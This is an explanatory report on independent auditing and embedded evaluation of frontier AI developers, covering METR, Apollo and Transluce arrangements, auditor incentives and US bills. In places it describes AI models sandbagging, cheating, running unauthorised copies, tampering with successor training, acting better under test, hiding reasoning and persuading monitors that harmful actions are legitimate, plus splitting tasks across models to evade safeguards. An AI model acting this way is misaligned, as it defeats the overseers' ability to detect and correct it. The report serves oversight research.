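Auditors can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI system read the model's reasoning. This system caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The method therefore works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the company's answers are true.

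Even an accurate audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings, and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion when a condition changes. Auditors might review a company's governance once a year, examine each big training run or release as it happens, and use automated tools to monitor filters and settings continuously. A three-week audit that began before Anthropic's classifier gap opened would have given a correct answer that later misled the people relying on it. Continuous monitoring might have caught the gap in days.

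### Clean audits in an unsafe industry

Suppose six developers each make one claim that passes the weaker audit in the example above, so each claim has a 4.5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the six claims is false is 24%. With the better audit, it is still 7%.

The total risk can be too high even if every developer's claim about its own risk is true. If six developers each truthfully claim a chance of catastrophe below 1% a year, their combined yearly risk could be almost 6%. A company that asks only whether its own risk is acceptable will not notice this. Anthropic's February report partly addressed this by claiming that the risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices. METR agreed, but other developers do not have the same practices, and an auditor at Anthropic cannot find out how far they differ.

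Audit errors may not be independent. If six auditors use the same flawed benchmark, all six can pass models with the same weakness, and an attack that works on one model may then work on the rest. Harm can also come from combining models that could each pass their own audit. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that an attacker can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model with good safeguards, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model without them.

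Brundage and colleagues wrote their audit framework for closed models, and only part of it applies to open-weight models such as GLM-5.3. They also deliberately left out what they call structural risks, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, or a society depending on AI so heavily that power cuts can paralyse it. Audits do not slow the race between developers, because each can follow its own safety policy while all of them together advance faster than researchers can develop safeguards.

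Someone would have to assess the industry as a whole, by trying the same attacks on every company's models, testing models in combination and adding up the risks. METR (2025) plans to do part of this by working with the companies to assess periodically whether the frontier AI industry in aggregate poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. Its assessment will therefore be least certain for developers that refuse to take part.

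## Outside evaluators working within AI companies

METR's early reviews of Anthropic relied mostly on documents Anthropic chose to share. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, so it can look for evidence the company has not offered. Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

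### Why a test before release comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late. First, companies use models internally long before releasing them, so a model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training before any outsider had tested it. Second, much of the danger depends on the company rather than the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every place where staff use AI and on what happens after an alarm. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

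Apollo says that a test of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

Embedding also helps evaluators assess models that recognise tests, because they can read records of the model doing real work for the company's staff. The model may still suspect a test during that work, but it has less reason to. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument, but its first two reasons don't depend on trusting Apollo.

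### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees have Anthropic's computers, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to the article, Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The six can therefore see how Anthropic trains its models and whether its safeguards work in practice.

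They do not see customers' data, legally privileged advice or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with its competitors, and because Anthropic considers architecture risky to leak and rarely important for judging risk. It says it will approve exceptions when the architecture matters.

For similar reasons, the contract separates the six from the rest of METR. This protects trade secrets, but it weakens one of the main arguments for outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, a collection of its work, argues that evaluators can build rare expertise in detecting deceptive models and use it at several developers. If the six found that a common type of monitor fails at Anthropic, they presumably could not warn the METR colleagues who assess OpenAI until the finding was public.

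Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and has to approve what they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's, which only METR has.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and may get wider access afterwards. For its pilot review of the February report, SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months and could have vetoed the result. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk from new ones.

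The consulting company Accenture, with its AI business Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither funding arrangement exists yet. Anthropic is also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which the evaluators would fund themselves. METR is funded by donations but has accepted free use of models from the companies it assesses.

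### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a separate question for each organisation. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

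The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two best-documented OpenAI agreements. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
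|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Overall risk, incidents and safeguards | Whether models subvert their developers' control | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
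| Conversations with staff | Encouraged | Freely only with pre-approved people | Not among the published terms |
| What the company can remove | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| If the evaluator objects | It can publish its view of a redaction | It can explain how limits affected its conclusions | It can appeal to executives and a board committee, and report refused requests |

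Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter such an employee from telling Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning.

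OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of the four choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a retreat. That seems right for now, though OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

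The narrow scope of METR's first assessment at OpenAI matters most for verifying commitments to slow down. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in that verification, but the assessment covers one training run that OpenAI has identified, so it cannot rule out others.

### What the public will be able to read

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not that it concerned a monitor.

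Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model that Apollo's argument for embedding was about, but it cannot publish any results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with influence over the company will read them. The public will not see the results unless OpenAI releases the model.

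Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This delay is harder to justify when they find that managers overruled the safety team than when they find a working jailbreak.

Anthropic's terms give METR more freedom. Anthropic cannot block a report, and it can remove only information in categories agreed beforehand, such as direct reproductions of confidential intellectual property. Anthropic has the final say on what belongs in a category, but METR can tell readers that it disagrees and how much access it really had.

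### What other developers have done

Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also called for embedded evaluators in September, but Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only developers that had announced such teams by early December. Google and Meta had given METR access earlier in the year for a joint pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR has also worked with Amazon on assessing frontier risk. These projects gave METR more than a model to test, but they did not embed its evaluators in the companies.

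The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. In June, METR (2026) summarised one reassuring finding, that it would be very hard for the models of the time to disable or fool the companies' monitors. The report also discloses concessions METR made in working with the companies. METR offered them a "silent exit" from the pilot and was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

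METR stands by its conclusions, and a report without any companies would have been of little use. But to reward the safer developer, rivals and customers most need comparisons between companies. To get companies to take part in its pilot, METR gave up the kind of pressure that shared grades put on nuclear executives.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's later reviews have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but for different reasons. On 20 October, METR published its review of how Anthropic's August report dealt with misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave little credit to safeguards or alignment training. It did not believe Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk. If METR is right, the risk will rise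 as models improve, and a report written in the same way could miss the increase.

春夏冬 describes some of the reasons. Anthropic had tested whether its models could conceal what they were doing, and used the results to judge whether they could evade its internal monitors. The test left out some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and real incidents later involved such tactics. Examples of worrying behaviour in the private version of the report also led METR to think that two ways AI could sabotage safety research were more likely than the public version implied, and that the monitors were weaker. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items and have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

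Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up that research appeared on the same day. According to Brinsa, from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and the benchmark data alone were consistent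 with anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult the tasks were assumed to be.

METR estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. If that is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

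None of these findings is publicly known to have changed a decision to train, use or release a model. The nearest thing to a change is a correction that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the February report. Better reporting is useful, but a company can correct a report without changing its other practices. The Belfer Center's collection of evaluation findings shows the same pattern across the industry.

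Timing is part of the reason. METR published its doubt about the early-warning threshold nearly four months after the date it applied to, long after any decision that depended on the threshold. An embedded team could raise such a doubt within days, but there is little evidence yet on whether embedding makes a difference. METR's October review was done under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text, and Apollo and Transluce had barely started by early December. The November documents let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October announcement.

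### The Forum's minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. The signatories include people from METR and Transluce, who were in effect describing the terms they hoped to get. Neither AI company meets all five of the letter's conditions.

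Under the letter's proposal, outside evaluators would have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close to this, but it also withholds architecture and legal advice. OpenAI gives far less access than the letter proposes.

The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI does better on this request, since Anthropic has so far given full access only to METR. Anthropic says it wants several evaluators to have full access and each to publish its own analysis.

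An independent evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture's billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Goodfire's independence is also questionable. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of independence.

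The fourth condition is transparency, which requires that redactions be limited in time and purpose and that evaluators have direct access to the company's board. OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information from Transluce's report is much too broad to meet the limit on redactions, but Transluce's right to go to the board committee meets the requirement for board access.

Finally, evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unwelcome report. Donations give METR some of this protection. Access is less secure than funding, and an evaluator without it has little to report. Transluce writes its first report knowing that it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for the larger assessment planned for 2027.

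### Testing a developer's claims

Good access does not tell an evaluator what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For models that might covertly work against their developers, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

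1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and attacks by testers suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

Apollo's work at OpenAI uses almost the same list. Because an outsider wrote the claims, OpenAI cannot make the assessment easier by promising little.

The third claim is very hard to prove, though easy to disprove. Suppose OpenAI's monitors cover 80% of internal use and catch 90% of the attempts that happen there. They would catch 72% of all attempts, so a single attempt would have a 28% chance of raising no alarm. A clean record is therefore only as convincing as the monitors' coverage and the evidence for the fourth claim. If a model can hide its reasoning, both claims fail.

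Checking a list of claims also focuses evaluators on dangers that somebody has already thought of. METR's assignment at OpenAI partly makes up for this because METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and can follow up whatever looks strange. The best arrangement would probably include both checking claims and this more open-ended investigation.

### Independence and usable evidence

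*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw.

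METR's reply, in effect, is its policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest. Its published work also counts in its favour, because an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably not have written that the company's evidence was inadequate or that its monitors were weaker than they looked. In the October review, exchanges with Anthropic before publication led only to small changes of wording and better methods for METR's experiments. But the *Frontier Risk Report* shows that METR softens some minor judgements to keep its relationships with companies, so the ties Gyges describes are not harmless.

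Gyges wrote the criticism a month before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic gave up its veto in those terms, which addresses part of the criticism. The terms do little about the size of the team and nothing about authority.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different concern, that evaluators can see a great deal and still give the public little that anyone can check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports similar concerns from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic. She said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

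Redactions made METR's November assessment harder to check, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that they were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation has merit, because a public description of how to double the speed of AI research would accelerate the race. But it means that the most important findings will often be the hardest to publish. It would help if two or three embedded teams saw the same evidence and reported separately, since readers could at least find out whether the teams agreed.

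### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks for two reasons that also apply to frontier developers: a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, and its failure would hurt the public.

METR has much less authority than American bank examiners, who can by law inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR has only the powers its contract with Anthropic gives it. If METR warned that a training run was dangerous and Anthropic carried on, METR could say so publicly but could not stop the run.

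METR has one advantage over bank examiners. It can publish its conclusions, while they must keep their findings and ratings secret. Publication may matter a good deal to a company that is selling shares or trying to keep its customers. However, expert warnings alone did not fix the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Publicity also works slowly, and only if readers believe conclusions whose evidence they may not be allowed to see.

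Regulators with legal powers do not always use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the problems, but their agency had not forced the bank to fix them. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could also find problems that go unfixed, and nobody behind them has the power to force a fix.

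A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover the evaluators' funding, access and independence, but does not mention any power to stop a training run or a release.

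## Who chooses, pays and oversees the auditors

On 3 December 2026, the six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that hires its own auditor normally also pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. In pollution control and accounting, this arrangement has produced unreliable audits.

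### How an honest auditor becomes lenient

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from checking Google's safety tests, and expects to keep the contract for five more years if Google is satisfied. The auditor then finds a gap in the tests that could reasonably be called minor or serious. Calling it serious puts $1 million of future profit at risk. The auditor can protect that money without lying, by accepting one more explanation from Google's staff or describing the gap more gently, and still believe that it was fair. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

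Audits can become lenient because companies choose their auditors, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three honest auditors each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a certain false claim. If the company could tell which auditors would miss the claim, the company would be caught only if all three would spot it, a 22% chance. Companies can't know a verdict in advance, but they can read an auditor's earlier reports to see how strict it is.

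Auditors can have ties to AI companies besides the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may hold shares in an AI company where they used to work, or may later take a job at a company they assessed.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000.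 Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was the 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. About half carried on as before. For the other half, which the researchers picked at random, four things changed:

- Assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
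- Central payment: a common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Repeat checks: staff from engineering colleges came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

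Near the end, the colleges repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants emitted more soot and dust than the law allowed, but the repeat readings found that 59% did. For 73% of the plants, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, where they attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

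Under the new system that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Better incentives therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, which is encouraging for a field that can't replace its auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of the fall, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the sample, so a plant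 could lose a great deal from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the checks, and even with repeat checks, auditors known to be lenient would still win business if plants chose their own auditors.

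Only some of this carries over to AI. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model's filters block requests for help with a virus, much as a college can resample emissions from a chimney. But no team can measure the true probability that a model will sabotage research, so nobody could pay auditors based on how accurately they estimate it. Enforcement is the larger gap, because no American regulator can shut down an AI developer after a bad report.

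### Accounting before and after 2002

American accounting had a similar problem on a much larger scale. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Large accounting firms were supposed to catch such failures by reviewing each other. Deloitte completed a review of Andersen around the time Enron collapsed, and Andersen passed.

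In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. Compulsory fees, mainly from listed companies, pay for it. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the job of hiring auditors to independent directors instead of executives.

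The company still pays its auditor, however, and can keep the same firm for decades. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, including the one Congress passed, that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

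Inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments did not let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about their clients' survival. The countries may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. In 2023 the board's inspectors still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits examined, though inspectors deliberately pick risky ones.

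### Pooled money and assigned auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose a system close to Gujarat's for AI. Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would be about $10 million to $50 million for each large company at 2025 levels. $10 million would buy at least 16 of the light audits that Brundage and colleagues price at up to $600,000 each.

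An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. Accreditation bodies would later certify them against common standards.

Gujarat's old audit system already had certificates and compulsory rotation, but false reporting by auditors was still widespread. Choosing and paying the assessors is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal. Rotation may even do harm in AI, because a new team could spend months learning how a developer's systems work.

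The plan is weakest on who controls the money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the Forum's members are the companies the fund would assess. If OpenAI voluntarily supplied a quarter of the budget, it could respond to a harsh report by threatening to stop paying. The accounting board does not have this problem because the law specifies who must pay its fees.

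Random assignment would also need some changes to work for AI. Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, but an AI auditor may be excellent at testing for biological weapons risks and poor at testing for deception by models. The fund could first list the assessors with the right skills and no conflict of interest, then choose among them at random.

### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal would let the developer choose its auditor but make the auditor answer to the state. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* describes independent verification organizations, expert bodies that would test AI systems against outcomes the government sets. The state would decide, for example, that a model must not help a novice make a nerve agent, and the verifiers would work out how to test that. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the idea, reports that bills to create such bodies have advanced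 in Virginia and Connecticut. The attraction is that private bodies can hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government department can.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, showed how licensing might work. The original bill let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court.

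That defence would make a certificate more valuable to developers, and a certificate from a lenient verifier would provide the same defence as one from a strict verifier. If developers can pick any licensed verifier, verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that they might. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

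SB 813 as introduced guarded against this by letting the attorney general revoke a verifier's designation if it lost its independence from the industry, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Waiting for harm is a weak deterrent, because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose a designation is worth $10 million to a verifier, and a careless certificate has a 2% chance each year of leading to visible harm. The expected penalty is $200,000 a year, so a verifier that gains a client worth $300,000 a year by being lenient still profits. If the state repeated enough tests to raise the chance of detection to 20%, the expected penalty would be $2 million a year.

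*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) modelled a market of private AI regulators and found that paying them only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly. Developers learn to behave just well enough to pass the existing checks, so regulators gain little from inventing better ones. Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The government can do that only if it finds out what they missed, which requires repeat checks.

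Threatening revocation is also harder when there are few verifiers. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms instead of five, and big companies would struggle to find auditors if another failed.

### What laws and bills require

By early December 2026, three American states had laws on frontier AI and Congress had three main bills before it. The table shows what outside checks on companies each would require.

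| Law or bill | Status | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits a year later | Annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organizations, and approval before release |
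| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. New York amended its act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template.

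Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit covers the company's compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The company must also publish a redacted report of the audit.

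Auditors get better access than most evaluators have had, but the company still hires them and writes the safety framework. The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would cost no more than the moderately thorough audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading developers.

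In September a coalition that included the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent. Gujarat's audits were mandatory too, so independence is the more important requirement, and the bills differ on what it means.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, that draft required audits twice a year by licensed verifiers, allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and protected the verifiers from liability. This protection would reduce the risk of a developer suing a verifier over a harsh report, but it would also make it harder for a model's victims to sue a verifier that had passed it carelessly.

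Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let developers pay evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, provided the payment does not depend on the results. Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The payment rule keeps the current fee independent of the results, but most of the pressure on evaluators comes from wanting to be hired again, which the rule does not address. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the whole draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

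The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem of companies paying their own auditors by using government evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that these evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and that models would have to meet government standards. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous model, so a bad result would have consequences, as it did in Gujarat. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect only 18 months after the act passed, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

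Public employees don't have to please a client, but they answer to political superiors. An administration that thinks pacing helps China might hold back an evaluator's warning, as senior officials held back the shutdown order for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. That would be harder to hide if a private team had access to the same evidence and the right to publish.

### How many auditors there are

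Nobody keeps a list of organisations qualified to audit a frontier developer, because there are no agreed qualifications. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that companies have no standard way to vet an evaluator and that evaluators have no legal protection. She added that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible right now".

Anthropic and OpenAI named six evaluators in October and November: METR, SecureBio, Accenture (with Faculty), Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Excluding Accenture and Goodfire, whose independence is doubtful, leaves four, all of which rely on developers for access. This rough count understates the skill available, because other groups run narrower tests and the American and British governments have their own testing bodies. But it is probably not much lower than the number of private teams that could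 examine a whole company.

Their funding is small and usually has some tie to the industry. METR is funded by donations but uses models that developers provide free of charge. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI, Brundage's institute for promoting audits, had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, who may want more accountability, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and would gain from more audits.

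The shortage looks easier to fix once one estimates how many people are needed. Six developers, each with three teams of six people (the size of METR's group at Anthropic), would need 108 evaluators. At $500,000 a year for each person, including equipment and overheads, they would cost $54 million a year. Six contributions to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would raise at least $60 million. But money alone will not produce 108 people with the right experience, because many who have it work for the developers and own shares in them.

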